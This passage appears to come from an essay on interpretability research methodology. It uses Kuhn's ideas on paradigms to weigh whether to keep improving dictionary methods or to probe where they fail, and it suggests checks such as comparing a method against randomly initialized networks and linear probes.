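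The two did disagree about how far from current ideas researchers should search. Shai thinks neuroscience lacks the right framework altogether. As weak evidence, he points out that neuroscience's approach hasn't taken researchers very far with artificial networks, even though they can run almost any experiment they like on them. Sharkey thinks current ideas are closer to correct. He replied that slow progress in neuroscience doesn't show how far away the solution is, and that ideas close to existing ones may have an advantage because a new paradigm needs a community to accept it.

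Someone who believes the field is doing normal science has good reason to keep improving dictionaries. Kuhn compared changing paradigms to retooling a factory, which is a waste unless the old tools have stopped working. Someone who believes there is a crisis might instead try to find out exactly where the old approach fails, as Chanin and colleagues did when they produced absorption with four made-up features. Kuhn also thought the inventors of new paradigms were almost always young or new to their field, which might encourage a newcomer to try something more radical, although he admitted nobody had studied this systematically.

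If there is no paradigm yet, a researcher should be more cautious about trusting the field's standard scores and more willing to read outside work, including the NLP literature on probes. On the engineering view, a researcher should start with a practical task and the simplest method that might solve it.

Many projects would be worth doing on any of these views. For example, a researcher with a new method for dividing a network into parts could run it on a randomly initialized copy of the network to check whether the parts reflect anything the network learned. The researcher could also compare the method with a linear probe on a practical task to check whether the task requires the parts.
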